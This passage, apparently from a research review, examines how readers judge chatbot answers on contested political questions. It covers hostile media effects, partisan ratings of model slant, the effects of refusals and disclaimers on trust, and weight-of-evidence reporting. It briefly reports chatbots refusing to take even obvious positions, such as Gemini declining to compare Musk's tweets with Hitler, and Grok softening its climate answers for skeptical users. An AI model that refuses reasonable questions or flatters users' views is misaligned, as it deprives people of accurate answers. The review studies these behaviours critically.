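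A full account may keep a chatbot from looking evasive only until the user asks again, which Stray and colleagues' participants had no chance to do. Suppose the student reads both cases and asks, "Fine, but which is it?" The chatbot has already given its arguments, so if a rule still prevents it from choosing, its next reply will look much more like the businessman's at the press conference. Gemma reached this point in Timoneda's audit when users pressed it for a verdict on abortion.

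## Why do opposing sides see slant in the same answer?

People on opposite sides of an issue can read the same answer and each conclude that it favours the other side. Psychologists call this the hostile media effect because they first measured it with news coverage. The effect makes it harder to tell whether readers notice curation. When a reader calls a chatbot's answer slanted, the cause may be the text, the reader's own politics, or both.

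### Two audiences for one broadcast

In September 1982, Lebanese militiamen killed civilians in two refugee camps in Beirut. Israel's army had just moved into the west of the city, and journalists on American television asked how far Israel was responsible for the killings. Vallone, Ross and Lepper (1985), in *The Hostile Media Phenomenon*, showed 144 Stanford students 36 minutes of this coverage, taken from six network news programmes. Beforehand, 68 of the students described themselves as generally pro-Israeli, 27 as pro-Arab and 49 as neutral or mixed. The table gives each group's average answers.

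| | Pro-Israeli | Neutral | Pro-Arab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment of Israel (1 = biased against, 5 = fair, 9 = biased in favour) | 2.9 | 3.8 | 6.7 |
| References to Israel that were favourable (%) | 16 | 19 | 42 |
| References to Israel that were unfavourable (%) | 57 | 54 | 26 |
| Neutral viewers who would turn more against Israel (%) | 68 | 65 | 37 |

Each side thought the programmes were biased against it and would turn undecided viewers against it. Each also guessed that the editors personally disagreed with it.

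The neutral students' answers were closer to those of the pro-Israeli group. Vallone and colleagues caution that this does not show the pro-Israeli students were right, because the study had no independent measure of how fair the coverage was. Neutral students who knew as much about the conflict as the typical partisan also gave ratings about midway between the two sides.

In both camps, students who rated their own knowledge more highly saw more bias against their side in the coverage. They may have been better at spotting what the programmes left out. But they also cared more about the conflict, and self-rated knowledge and concern were so closely linked that it is hard to separate their effects in this experiment.

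### Three explanations

A dishwasher who wants a higher minimum wage and a café owner who doesn't might both read this chatbot reply: "Most small increases have eliminated few jobs, but a large one is riskier." There are three main explanations for how each could see it as slanted against their side.

- Different standards: they agree that the reply is in the middle, but neither thinks the truth is.
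- Selective recall: the dishwasher remembers the warning about large rises, and the owner remembers the reassurance about small ones.
- Different categorisation: both remember "few jobs", but the dishwasher counts it as a point against a rise and the owner counts it as playing down the losses.

Lee Ross, one of the three psychologists, used colours to explain different standards to The Washington Post. If one person thinks the world is black and another thinks it is white, both will think someone who calls it grey is biased.

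The Beirut experiment supports this explanation, but suggests it is not the only one. The two sides reported very different numbers of favourable and unfavourable references, so they disagreed about what they had watched as well as about whether it was fair. When Vallone and colleagues adjusted for those reports, a large difference in perceived bias remained. Later experiments with stricter tests have mostly supported different categorisation.

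If opposing readers categorise the same sentence differently, a chatbot might help by wording its answer more clearly, for instance by stating which side usually cites a fact and why. But if they apply different standards, no compromise wording will satisfy both sides. This seems to have been true of some readers who objected to balanced answers on abortion in the study by Stray and colleagues.

### How strong the effect is, and when it fades

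Glenn Hansen and Hyunjung Kim pooled 34 studies of the hostile media effect in 2011. *The Hostile Media Effect* (Krismer, 2020) reports that they found an average correlation of 0.296 (95 percent confidence interval 0.223 to 0.367). If the two sides are equal in size, this is equivalent to a gap of about 0.6 standard deviations between them.

Krismer objects in a master's thesis that some of those studies were surveys about "the media" in general, so conservatives and liberals may have been judging different programmes. Krismer counted only experiments in which both sides saw the same material, and found an average effect of 0.67 standard deviations across 23 studies (confidence interval 0.42 to 0.93). This is similar to Hansen and Kim's result, which makes the average fairly convincing, at least for news. Hansen and Kim found a stronger effect among people more involved in the issue, but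 Krismer found no significant difference.

The effect doesn't always appear. Vallone and colleagues first tried to produce it with articles about the 1980 US presidential election, but the election was over, few participants still felt strongly, and no general hostile bias appeared. The effect also depends on the source. In a 2006 experiment by Albert Gunther and Janice Liebhart, partisans saw an article about genetically modified food as hostile when they thought a journalist had written it, but not when they thought a student had. One theory is that people worry about how a source with a large audience will influence others.

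It is hard to predict from this how people will react to a chatbot, because each reply has an audience of one but the same system answers a very large number of other people. A user who thinks only about their own conversation might be less defensive than one who thinks about the answers the rest of the country is getting.

### Do people expect a machine to be impartial?

The "machine heuristic" is another reason to expect less hostility towards AI. People who use this mental shortcut assume that a machine is objective because it has no feelings or interests of its own, so they should suspect a chatbot of bias less readily than they would suspect a reporter.

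In *Can AI-generated news reduce hostile media perceptions?* (2025), Kubin and von Sikorski tested whether readers perceive less hostile bias in an article attributed to an AI. They gave Americans an article on gun regulation with three arguments for regulation and three against. The byline named a human journalist, an AI called JAMIE, or both, and the text was otherwise identical. Compared with the human byline, the AI byline reduced perceptions of hostile bias by 0.53 points on a seven-point scale in the first experiment (408 people) and by 0.38 in the second (789 people). The joint byline had no significant effect on average.

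The details fit the machine heuristic poorly. If trust in machines had produced the drop, people who liked AI should have shown it most, but only people with negative or moderate views of AI showed it. Huh and colleagues suggest that these readers expected little from an AI and were pleasantly surprised by a professional article. If so, the benefit may have shrunk since the experiments in autumn 2022, because a well-written AI article no longer surprises many people. The researchers dropped roughly a fifth of their recruits, including those who failed to identify the author, so the results describe readers who pay attention to bylines.

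Other experiments give less reason to expect an AI source to offer much protection against perceived slant. Jia and Liu (2021), in *Algorithmic or Human Source?*, showed 511 Americans headlines that were favourable, neutral or hostile to Donald Trump. His supporters and opponents disagreed about how biased the slanted headlines were, regardless of whether the byline named a human, an algorithm or an algorithm with human help. Readers also found the human source more credible. *Can AI Become Walter Cronkite?* (2025) reports that people saw AI journalists as less biased than human ones but trusted them less, so seeming impartial may not make an AI more trusted.

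AI's reputation for impartiality may not extend to conversation. In an experiment published in 2026, 1,059 Germans read the same health advice about sunscreen containing nanoparticles, from either a chatbot or a human scientist. They rated the scientist as more objective, although the researchers had expected the reverse. They also rated the scientist as more trustworthy (5.64 out of 7, against 5.11 for the chatbot). The two ratings were so closely correlated that participants may hardly have distinguished objectivity from trustworthiness.

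A scientist is a harder comparison for a chatbot than a reporter is, though, and the researchers chose sunscreen partly because few people have strong views about it. Their experiment therefore shows that people don't automatically consider a chatbot more objective than a person, but it can't show whether opposing sides would disagree less about a chatbot's answer.

When people do hold the machine heuristic, the belief that machines are objective, it can mislead them. In *AI-Supported Information Seeking*, participants read AI search results that were biased for or against ranked-choice voting, a system in which voters list candidates in order of preference. The biased results had more influence on participants who held this belief. A chatbot that seems impartial will draw fewer complaints, but this may be partly because people overlook real bias in its answers.

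### Slant that both parties see

The hostile media effect alone would lead Republicans to think chatbots lean left and Democrats to think they lean right, but the largest study of the question found a different pattern.

In 2025, Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies. They then had 10,007 Americans compare the answers in pairs and judge their slant, which produced 180,126 assessments. According to the Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs*, the answers were anonymous, so participants could not mark one down because they disliked the company behind it.

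*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that both Republicans and Democrats thought nearly all the models leaned left on 18 of the 30 questions. Republicans saw a left lean in the models of all eight companies and Democrats in those of seven, and Republicans saw a stronger lean. Participants rated OpenAI's models the most slanted, with about four times the slant of Google's, which came closest to neutral. Entrepreneur's *These Are the Most (and Least) Biased AI Models* lists Google's Gemini as showing no slant on 21 topics, a left lean on six and a right lean on three.

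A little arithmetic shows how this differs from the Beirut result. Let A and B be the two sides' average ratings, measured from the neutral point, so that a negative number is a lean one way and a positive number a lean the other way. If partisanship pushes the two sides equally far in opposite directions, then:

shared rating = (A + B) ÷ 2

partisan shift = (B − A) ÷ 2

In the Beirut study, the pro-Israeli group's rating was 2.1 points below the midpoint and the pro-Arab group's was 1.7 above it. The shared rating, the average of the two, is therefore −0.2. The partisan shift, each group's distance from that average, is 1.9, so nearly all of the perceived bias depended on which side the viewer was on. Westwood and colleagues found a different pattern, in which both parties see a lean in the same direction but one sees more of it. As a hypothetical example, if Republicans rated a chatbot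 at −3, where negative means left, and Democrats rated it at −1, the shared rating would be −2 and the partisan shift would be 1.

Researchers call this pattern the relative hostile media effect. Krismer distinguishes it from the absolute effect, in which opposing sides see neutral coverage as biased in opposite directions. So partisanship affects how people read chatbots, but it can't easily explain why Democrats also see them as leaning left.

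Something in the answers probably does lead both parties to see slant. For example, an Alibaba model's reply on the death penalty argued for abolition and mentioned neither victims' families nor deterrence, which readers of either party could notice. But the shared rating doesn't measure the text alone. Participants knew that they were judging AI, and both parties may have heard that AI leans left. They could also share an idea of where the political centre is, and somebody from another country might put it elsewhere.

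### The price of sounding neutral

When Westwood and colleagues instructed the models to take a neutral stance, participants saw less slant, and Republicans became modestly more interested in using the models. Harrison adds that users considered the neutral answers higher in quality and were more likely to trust them.

The instruction worked at least partly by changing the vocabulary. The neutral answers contained more words such as "balance", "complex" and "sides", and phrases such as "careful consideration". These are the words of the stock disclaimer in the minimum-wage example. A developer could make its chatbot look less partisan while making the curation easier to see. The tradeoff was worthwhile in this study, but participants were comparing answers for slant and didn't see the same phrases in every conversation for a month.

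Neutral wording can also favour one side. Hall warned that it may reinforce the status quo, since a reply that presents good arguments for and against a reform gives people little reason to change anything.

### Newer tests, different verdicts

Readers' ratings are slow and expensive to collect, so they lag behind the models. In *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall reports a second round of ratings, covering major models released by late summer 2025. Readers again saw all of them except Gemini as left-leaning, and this time they rated xAI's Grok the furthest left. Democrats saw a left slant in three of the five models. Members of both parties and independents rated answers higher in quality when they considered them unslanted.

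Tests from 2026 mostly classify newer models' answers without asking readers how they perceive them. In June, The Washington Post tested chatbots on political questions designed by researchers. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80 percent of its answers and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 70 percent, while Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both sides in 93 percent. Grok leaned left more often than right. But News Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) reports that when the company Forum AI studied answers to news questions a month earlier, Grok's biased answers mostly leaned right, while those of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini leaned left.

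A single number can't describe Grok's political slant, because the tests used different questions and judges, and Grok itself may have changed between them. Questionnaires also can't place refusals on a left-right scale, and when Brookings gave seven chatbots political quizzes for *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*, Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 repeatedly refused to answer.

AI judges would be cheaper than human readers, but they are slanted too. *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) found that models often labelled neutral news articles as left-leaning. The models correctly identified 19 percent of far-left articles but only 2 percent of far-right ones.

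### When readers call an accurate answer slanted

Whether an answer seems slanted depends on its readers and is separate from whether it is accurate. "Humans are warming the climate" is accurate, but some readers will think it leans left. In 2024, someone asked Gemini whether Elon Musk's tweets or Hitler had harmed society more, and it replied that this was for each person to decide. Hall uses this absurd refusal to take a side to show where neutrality at all costs leads.

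Hall gives the same warning about his own measure: being factually correct and seeming neutral may not always go together. He and his colleagues don't think this distorted their results, because they mostly asked about trade-offs between values, which facts can't settle. They planned to study questions with clear factual answers next. Hall thought readers might hear bias in a chatbot's tone even when it just gives them facts.

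Accuracy therefore needs to be tested separately from slant. Forum AI checked chatbots' answers for factual errors as well as bias, and found at least one factual error in nearly 36 percent of the answers about elections, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). Readers who don't know the right answer can't be expected to find such errors by looking for slant.

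A developer who learns that 60 percent of readers think an answer about the minimum wage leans left still doesn't know whether to change it. The answer might omit the risk to jobs, in which case the developer should add it. It might accurately report that a small rise would probably eliminate few jobs, in which case softening that sentence would misinform readers, even if it pleased some of them. Or the complaints might come almost entirely from people who oppose any rise, while supporters complain of the opposite slant. Moving the answer towards one group would then only bring more complaints from the other.

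Breaking the ratings down by party would help identify the third case, since the two sides' ratings would point in opposite directions. It wouldn't separate the first two, because Democrats and Republicans can agree that an answer leans left whether it leaves something out or the evidence favours the left on that question. Somebody has to check the answer against the research to find out which.

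## Does distrust of one answer spread to the others?

In the most direct test so far, people disliked an AI system's refusals but believed its other answers about as much as they would have anyway. The test left out politics, though, where distrust seems most likely to spread. Someone who thinks a chatbot is dodging a question about the minimum wage, for example, might go on to doubt what it writes about a rash or a tax form. Other studies, most of them about news, suggest that doubt spreads when people hear a warning about a whole source, and much less when a label marks a single item.

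### Disliked refusals, unchanged beliefs

In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Mahjabin Nahar and colleagues had 599 US adults each read 18 questions, such as "What happens if you swallow gum?", with replies from an AI system. One group saw no refusals. The others saw two or four refusals, which said "I'm unable to answer that question", either alone or with the explanation that the system couldn't find enough relevant information or had found conflicting information. Half of the remaining answers were true, and half were false versions the researchers had made from true answers using AI models.

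Participants rated the accuracy of the definite answers and their satisfaction with every reply, both from 1 to 5. The table gives the averages.

| What the group saw | Accuracy of true answers | Accuracy of false answers | Satisfaction with refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| No refusals | 3.98 | 3.06 | – |
| Two refusals, no reason | 3.86 | 3.06 | 1.23 |
| Two refusals, with reasons | 3.89 | 3.05 | 1.91 |
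| Four refusals, no reason | 3.92 | 3.11 | 1.24 |
| Four refusals, with reasons | 3.91 | 3.16 | 1.41 |

Participants strongly disliked the refusals and were more satisfied even with false answers. But the differences between groups in the two accuracy columns are small and not statistically significant. The ratings did reflect real differences in accuracy, since every group rated true answers at least 0.75 points above false ones.

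The result counts against spillover in both directions. Belief in the system's other answers should have fallen if refusals had made it look incompetent, and risen if they had made it look careful. Nahar and colleagues also asked participants how confident they thought the AI was in each answer, and refusals elsewhere again made no significant difference.

Participants who ignored the refusals were right to do so, because half of the definite answers were false in every group, but they had no way of knowing that. A real system that declines to answer when it is unsure should be right more often when it does answer, and this experiment suggests that users wouldn't trust its answers more as a result.

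Refusals also did not clearly lower ratings of the system as a whole. Participants scored it on 13 items, including how trustworthy, competent and useful it seemed. The system that never refused averaged 0.09 points more than the others, which was not a significant difference. The exception was participants with a strong "need for cognitive closure", meaning that they want definite answers and dislike uncertainty. Among those one standard deviation above average on this trait, the system that never refused scored 0.41 points higher. Refusals therefore harmed the system's reputation with some people, though there was no clear sign that those people doubted its other answers more.

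Giving a reason for refusals raised satisfaction by 0.68 points among participants who got two refusals, but by only 0.18 points, not a significant change, among those who got four. Nobody knows why, but repetition may play a part. Participants who got four refusals read each reason twice instead of once, and a repeated reason may start to seem formulaic. A developer that explains its refusals on political topics could have the same problem with someone who asks about politics every day.

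### What the refusal experiment leaves open

Nahar and colleagues deliberately avoided polarizing topics such as politics and religion. They asked about tap water, cracked knuckles and phones left on the charger, topics on which few readers would suspect a company of hiding something. The reasons given for refusals in the study were also missing or conflicting information, never a company's rules. By the earlier Bayesian argument, a broad discount is reasonable only if the reader suspects a company rule.

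The order of the replies would also have made any spillover look smaller than it was. The refusals came at random points, so participants rated some answers before seeing any refusal. On average, this would apply to a third of the definite answers in the groups with two refusals (about 5 of 16) and a fifth in the groups with four (about 3 of 14). Those ratings can't show spillover, but they are averaged with the rest.

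Four unexplained refusals lowered the rated accuracy of true answers by 0.06 points compared with no refusals. Based on the study's standard errors, the true change could plausibly be anywhere from a fall of 0.24 points to a rise of 0.12. This rules out a large drop in belief, but the study could have missed a small one.

The session also lasted only about 17 minutes, and participants read replies to questions somebody else had chosen. They had no essay to finish and couldn't argue with the system. A person who gets the same refusal for months, on questions they care about, might react differently.

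### When the warning is about the whole system

General warnings about AI do lower people's trust in it broadly. Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* with 500 US adults and health information. A comparison group saw only the usual small print below the chat, "AI can make mistakes". The rest first read cards, each describing one risk of AI models, with an example health conversation and an explanation of what was wrong with the reply. Everybody then read the same five conversations, on diabetes, low mood, loneliness, arthritis and healthy eating, with unedited answers from ChatGPT.

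The cards lowered trust in AI for health information from 3.13 to 2.73 on a five-point scale, a fall of 0.45 standard deviations. Participants also saw AI as less competent and less honest, and were less willing to follow its advice or share personal details with it. Cards about health risks lowered trust more than cards about general risks.

Participants did not become more confident about when to rely on AI, however. Average confidence was 3.97 without the cards and 3.85 with them, not a significant difference. When Zhou and colleagues asked participants to write down their reactions, many resolved to be careful and check important information, but few wrote what they would check or how, and one concluded that AI "can not be trusted".

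The loss of trust may still be justified. Without the cards, the people who did worst on a short test of AI knowledge trusted AI the most, and the cards reduced their trust more than other people's. But Zhou and colleagues didn't test whether the cards helped anyone tell good answers from bad ones. Someone who trusts every answer a little less will accept fewer bad answers but also reject more good ones.

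Even this general warning didn't affect every use equally. Participants rated their comfort with using AI and ordinary web search for five kinds of health task. The cards significantly shifted their preferences away from AI for medical questions and help with an impairment, by about 0.3 standard deviations each. They made little difference to preferences for healthy living advice or emotional companionship, and people preferred AI for companionship with or without the cards.

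This experiment is weak evidence that one guarded answer would do the same. The cards were about AI models in general, so a reader who believed them would apply them to every answer. A hedged answer on the effects of the minimum wage is about one topic, and a student would have to suspect a company rule that also affects medicine before it led them to distrust the chatbot's medical advice. The small fall in general trust after DiGiuseppe and Robison's bias warnings is weak evidence for the same reason, because those warnings were also about the system.

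A stock disclaimer such as "As an AI, I don't take political positions" falls somewhere in between. It appears in one answer but describes the whole system, so it might affect trust more widely than "the estimates vary" would. Zhou and colleagues' study can't show whether it does, because they used a stock disclaimer as their starting point and had no group without one.

### General warnings and true headlines

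Research on false news offers a more precise comparison, because experimenters can test whether a warning reduces belief in true claims. But it is about social media posts, so it applies to AI systems only by analogy.

*Real Solutions for Fake News?* (Clayton, Blair and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment with 2,994 Americans in May 2017. Most rated the accuracy of nine political headlines, six false and three true, from 1 (not at all accurate) to 4 (very accurate). Some first read a general warning about misleading articles, modelled on one Facebook had used. Some saw a tag on four of the false headlines, either "Disputed" or "Rated false" by two fact-checking sites. The table gives the change in rated accuracy when participants saw only the general warning or only one kind of tag.

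| | General warning | "Disputed" tags | "Rated false" tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| False headlines with a tag | – | −0.24 | −0.34 |
| False headlines without a tag | −0.08 | +0.02 | +0.04 |
| True headlines | −0.12 | +0.06 | +0.03 |

The general warning lowered belief in true headlines at least as much as in false ones. Both effects were small, around a tenth of a standard deviation. The tags lowered belief in the headlines that carried them two to four times as much as the warning did, and had no significant effect on untagged headlines.

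In Clayton and colleagues' data, the general warning no longer reduced belief in true headlines among people who also saw "Rated false" tags (−0.12 + 0.14 = +0.02). The tags may have shown people which headlines to doubt. This is one result among many in the study, so it could be due to chance. If it held for chatbots, though, a company could limit the harm from a general disclaimer by also marking the specific claims that are weak.

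Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024), in *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*, found a similar drawback with a wider range of messages. Their 6,127 participants in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong saw posts containing fact-checks, tips for spotting bad information, or news coverage of misinformation, then judged true and false claims. The researchers tested an existing version of each message and one they had designed to do less harm.

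In the United States and Poland, four of the six versions made people more sceptical of true claims, with effects between 0.10 and 0.16 in the study's regressions. The redesigned versions did no better than the originals. None of the six had a significant effect on scepticism in Hong Kong, where the sample was younger.

Their fact-checks complicate the contrast between general warnings and specific labels. Each fact-check dealt with particular claims, yet one version made readers in the United States more sceptical of other, true claims, and the second version did the same in Poland. So doubt about one item can sometimes spread to others, though it is hard to know why it did so here and not with the tags. A post that reports a politician's false claim may remind readers how much false information is around, while a small tag under a headline may not.

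When Hoes and colleagues questioned the American participants again a week later, the slight increase in scepticism had disappeared, along with the benefits. Most of the messages didn't change people's trust in institutions such as journalism and science.

Results measured one week after a single exposure are a poor guide to how people respond to chatbots, since users may see the same disclaimer every day. Repetition could sustain their scepticism, or they could stop noticing the disclaimer.

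### Unmarked answers can gain credibility

Putting warnings on some items can also have the opposite effect and make the others more believable. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020), in *The Implied Truth Effect*, showed 5,271 Americans 24 headlines, 12 of them false. For one group, half of those false headlines carried the warning "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers". This group judged the headlines with a warning less accurate than the comparison group did, but judged the headlines without one more accurate.

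Pennycook and colleagues show that a reader who follows Bayes' rule would trust untagged headlines more when some false ones are tagged. As an invented example, suppose a reader thinks that 50 of 100 headlines are true, and that fact-checkers have examined 40 percent of them and tagged the false ones without mistakes. The checkers will have tagged 20 of the 50 false headlines. Of the 80 untagged headlines, 50 are true, so the chance that an untagged headline is true rises from 50 to 62.5 percent.

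If the checkers also mark the true headlines they examine, a missing tag means only that nobody has checked the headline, and the chance goes back to 50 percent. A second experiment, with 1,568 people, supported this. When the researchers stamped some false headlines "FALSE", people became more willing to consider sharing the unstamped ones, but not when some true headlines were also stamped "TRUE".

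The effect is probably small. Clayton and colleagues cite an estimate of 0.03 from an early draft of the same research. Their own estimates for untagged false headlines (0.02 and 0.04) were similar but too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

A chatbot that adds a disclaimer to its answers about abortion but not to its answers about wages may lead to the same inference. The student could take the missing disclaimer as a sign that company policy didn't shape the wage answer, when it may only mean that nobody wrote a disclaimer for that topic. Visible curation on one topic would then make readers less likely to suspect hidden curation on others.

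So far there is little sign of an implied truth effect with AI systems, in which refusing or hedging on some answers makes people trust the rest more. Nahar and colleagues found no gain for the answers that a refusing system did give. In the medical experiment by Kim and colleagues, people were no more confident in a hedging system's unhedged answers than in those of a system that never hedged. The closest result comes from Villavicencio and colleagues, who found that people agreed with the AI more often when it had highlighted individual uncertain words.

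This may be because a fact-checker who tags a headline is judging somebody else's article, which has no bearing on the fact-checker's own reliability, whereas a chatbot that hedges is marking its own claim as doubtful. Readers might learn from the hedge that the chatbot flags its weak answers, which should raise their confidence in the others, but also that it has weak answers, which should lower it. These effects could roughly cancel out, in which case an experiment that measured only the net change in confidence would find little or no effect.

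### From one AI system to the next

Distrust could also spread from one company's chatbot to another's, though the main evidence predates most people's everyday experience with several rival chatbots. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reports 13 studies, with 3,724 participants, on government uses of AI such as allocating benefits and law enforcement. People generalized more broadly from an AI system's failure than from a person's. For example, an algorithm's mistake in calculating someone's benefits lowers trust in other algorithms more than a clerk's mistake lowers trust in other clerks.

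The researchers attribute this to people's tendency to see outsiders as much alike, and to see AI systems as more alike than human officials. The researchers don't think it reflects a general dislike of algorithms.

Distrust may not spread this way after guarded answers. An AI that wrongly cuts somebody's benefits has harmed that person by mistake, while a chatbot that declines to take sides on abortion may have done what its developer wanted. People may also see chatbots as less alike now that many have used more than one and the companies advertise their differences. Users who think Grok and Claude have different politics would have less reason to blame one for the other's evasions. But a disclaimer that begins "As an AI" encourages people to see the evasion as something all AI systems do.

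Some failures probably spread distrust further than others. Marginal Revolution's *How badly do humans misjudge AIs?* (2024) quotes the abstract of a study in which people judged AI by human standards of difficulty. When an AI failed at something people find easy, they inferred too much about how it would do on other tasks. An accountant who can't add probably can't do your taxes, but the same inference is less reasonable for an AI because its strengths and weaknesses don't follow the human pattern. In the study's field experiment with an AI that gave parenting advice, users drew strong conclusions from unhelpful answers that looked less like what a person would write, even though these were no less informative than other unhelpful answers.

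By this reasoning, an evasive reply to an easy question should do the most damage. Most people know that the minimum wage is a hard subject, so a hedge there shouldn't make a chatbot look stupid. A refusal to name the winner of an election held years ago might, because any adult could answer. Nahar and colleagues' results don't fully fit this prediction, since their system declined to answer questions as simple as whether tap water is safe to drink, yet trust in its other answers didn't fall. Perhaps people don't see a refusal as a failure the way they do a wrong answer.

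### The missing experiment

The best-supported kind of spillover is a modest loss of trust after people are warned about a whole source, which can happen even if they never see a guarded answer. There is also fair evidence that an error by one AI system makes people distrust others, at least in government. There is only weak evidence that one guarded answer makes people doubt the same chatbot on unrelated subjects, and for everyday factual questions the best test suggests that it doesn't.

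None of these experiments shows people visible hedging on political topics and then measures their trust in answers on other topics. An experiment that did both could start by having every participant ask a chatbot the same five political questions. One group would get plain answers with sources, a second the same answers under a stock disclaimer, a third hedges that match the evidence, and a fourth refusals. Nobody would mention bias or company rules.

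Everyone would then get the same answers to a second set of questions, some more closely related to the first set than others. Some would be political, such as the effects of rent control, some would be factual but close to politics, such as the safety of nuclear power, and some would be about everyday tasks, such as boiling an egg. Some of the answers should be wrong, so that the researchers could tell whether participants doubted mainly the wrong answers or all of them. Participants would give their own estimate before and after reading each answer, and would rate the chatbot only at the end. For some participants, a chatbot with a different name would give the second set of answers.

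If people discounted the AI's answer about rent control but not its answer about eggs, that would fit the earlier Bayesian prediction. Discounting both answers would look more like resentment than inference.

The experiment would have to be large. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations between two groups, researchers need roughly 16 ÷ d² people in each. Clayton and colleagues found an effect of 0.12 for true headlines. Detecting an effect that small would take about 1,100 people per group, whereas Nahar and colleagues had about 120. Asking each person several questions would reduce the number somewhat.

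The study should also last longer than one sitting. Participants could use the chatbot for their own purposes for a month and get the guarded answers whenever they raised politics. The researchers could then see whether people who had seen many disclaimers still asked the chatbot their medical and legal questions or had begun to take them elsewhere.

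## How can a model say that a view is contested and stay credible?

A chatbot can say that a question is contested without sounding evasive if it names what people disagree about, draws a conclusion where the evidence supports one, and discloses any rule that stops it from saying more. Most of the support for this advice comes from experiments on news coverage and health messages. The newest experiments with AI systems used everyday factual questions or deliberately manipulative chatbots, so it is uncertain how well the advice would work for politics.

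### Naming what is disputed

When a student asks about raising the minimum wage, a model should explain whether people disagree about facts, forecasts or values, rather than just call it "a complex topic." It could separate the questions of what happened to jobs after past increases, what a new increase would do, and whether higher pay for some workers is worth lost jobs for others. The student would then know which disagreements better research could settle.

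Vague signals of doubt are easy to misread. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight American chatbot users about labels that show how confident an AI system is. Some took a percentage to mean the probability that the answer was right, while others took it to mean how much of the answer was accurate or came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant that the system had already checked its work. Several switched between meanings during their interview. The sample is too small to show how common each reading is, but "this is contested" is probably even easier to misread than a percentage.

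Naming the type of disagreement fails if the chatbot puts a question in the wrong category. Calling human-caused climate change a matter of opinion makes a settled fact look open, and treating "should the minimum wage be raised?" as purely a question for economists hides the trade-off it involves. Whether doing so correctly makes a chatbot more credible is untested.

### Saying where the evidence points

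Presenting two sides equally can mislead people when the evidence strongly favours one. Dixon and Clarke (2013), in *Heightening Uncertainty Around Certain Science*, gave 327 people news articles about either the discredited claim that vaccines cause autism or an unrelated topic. Those who read claims on both sides were less certain that vaccines don't cause autism and more likely to think experts were divided.

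One remedy is weight-of-evidence reporting, in which a journalist describes both positions and says which one most of the evidence supports. The BBC and the American broadcaster NPR have adopted similar guidance.

Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, tested this remedy under favourable conditions. He showed 402 Americans one statement each about economics, with the exact percentages of an expert panel who agreed, disagreed or were uncertain. Some participants also read a comment from one economist who agreed and one who disagreed. The experts largely agreed with two of the four statements, including one favouring a carbon tax over fuel-economy rules for cars (93 percent agreed and 2 percent disagreed). They were divided on the other two, one of which appears to be the 2013 panel question about minimum wages and low-skilled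 workers' jobs.

The paired comments made the experts seem less united on the statements they largely agreed about, and made participants less likely to think there was enough agreement to guide government policy. The comments made little difference on the statements that divided the experts. Two short quotations partly outweighed the exact figures, even though Koehler had told participants that he was showing one comment from each side.

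Balance can also affect how people see experts in general. In an earlier experiment, Koehler gave participants counts of good and bad reviews for ten films, and some also read the best and worst review of each. Those who read the reviews thought critics disagreed more, by about 1.1 standard deviations. A chatbot that balances every answer could leave its users thinking that experts rarely agree.

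Other results are more encouraging. Imundo and Rapp (2021) ran three experiments on climate change. Reading a contrarian view lowered people's estimates of expert agreement, even when the consensus view appeared beside it and whether or not the contrarian was an expert. But estimates did not drop among people who then read a statement of where the evidence lay, and some of their beliefs moved closer to the consensus. *The influence of weight-of-evidence strategies on audience perceptions of (un)certainty* also reports that describing how expert opinion was divided reduced the doubt that lopsided claims had created.

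These results can be reconciled with Koehler's because he compared his participants with people who had seen only the figures. A clear statement about the evidence could undo most of the effect of a contrarian quotation and still leave people less sure than if they had never read the quotation. The wording may matter too, since a sentence can state the conclusion that readers would have to work out from a table of percentages.

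Explaining false balance seems to work better than giving the stronger side more speakers. Schmid, Schwarzer and Betsch (2020), in *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism*, had 887 people watch a mock television debate about vaccinating against an invented disease. In some versions three advocates of vaccination faced three deniers, and in others five advocates faced one. Outnumbering the denier didn't detectably protect viewers against the denier's arguments, but a short explanation of false balance before the debate did. Of these experiments, this one is also the closest to a newsroom explaining its own process to its audience. The participants in the first experiment were psychology students, and Schmid and colleagues limit their conclusion to highly educated people. The result suggests that a chatbot would do better to write "equal space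 here doesn't mean equal evidence" than to simply give the stronger side more paragraphs.

Inventing doubt about a settled question can also reduce trust in the source. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) changed its website to say that studies had not ruled out a link between infant vaccines and autism. *CDC communication undermines trust in vaccines*, by Robert Böhm and colleagues, tested the change on 2,989 American adults. According to *Words matter*, a report from the infectious disease research centre CIDRAP, people who read the new text thought vaccines riskier and trusted the CDC less, whatever their politics. The new text also accused health authorities of ignoring studies, which may have caused some of the lost trust.

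Rode, Dent and Ditto (2022), in *Climate Change Consensus Messages May Cause Reactance in Conservatives*, combined 20 experiments with 19,200 participants. They found no evidence that stating the scientific consensus on climate change backfires overall, though they concluded that it may provoke resistance among conservatives. *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) reports that three open models did not resort to false balance when users doubted the science of climate change, vaccines or evolution, although Timoneda found that Grok softened its climate answers for skeptics.

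A chatbot asked about minimum wages and jobs could make the opposite mistake and claim a consensus to sound decisive. Reviewers disagree about what most studies show, so an honest answer has to include that disagreement.

### Giving each side its best case

Where people disagree about values, a chatbot can give each side's strongest argument and its reply to the other side. The best support for this format is Stray and colleagues' finding that readers on opposing sides both approved of balanced AI answers. Koehler's experiment also suggests that paired arguments do little harm when experts really are divided. Using the format for a settled fact creates false balance, so the chatbot has to decide what kind of question it is answering before it picks a format.

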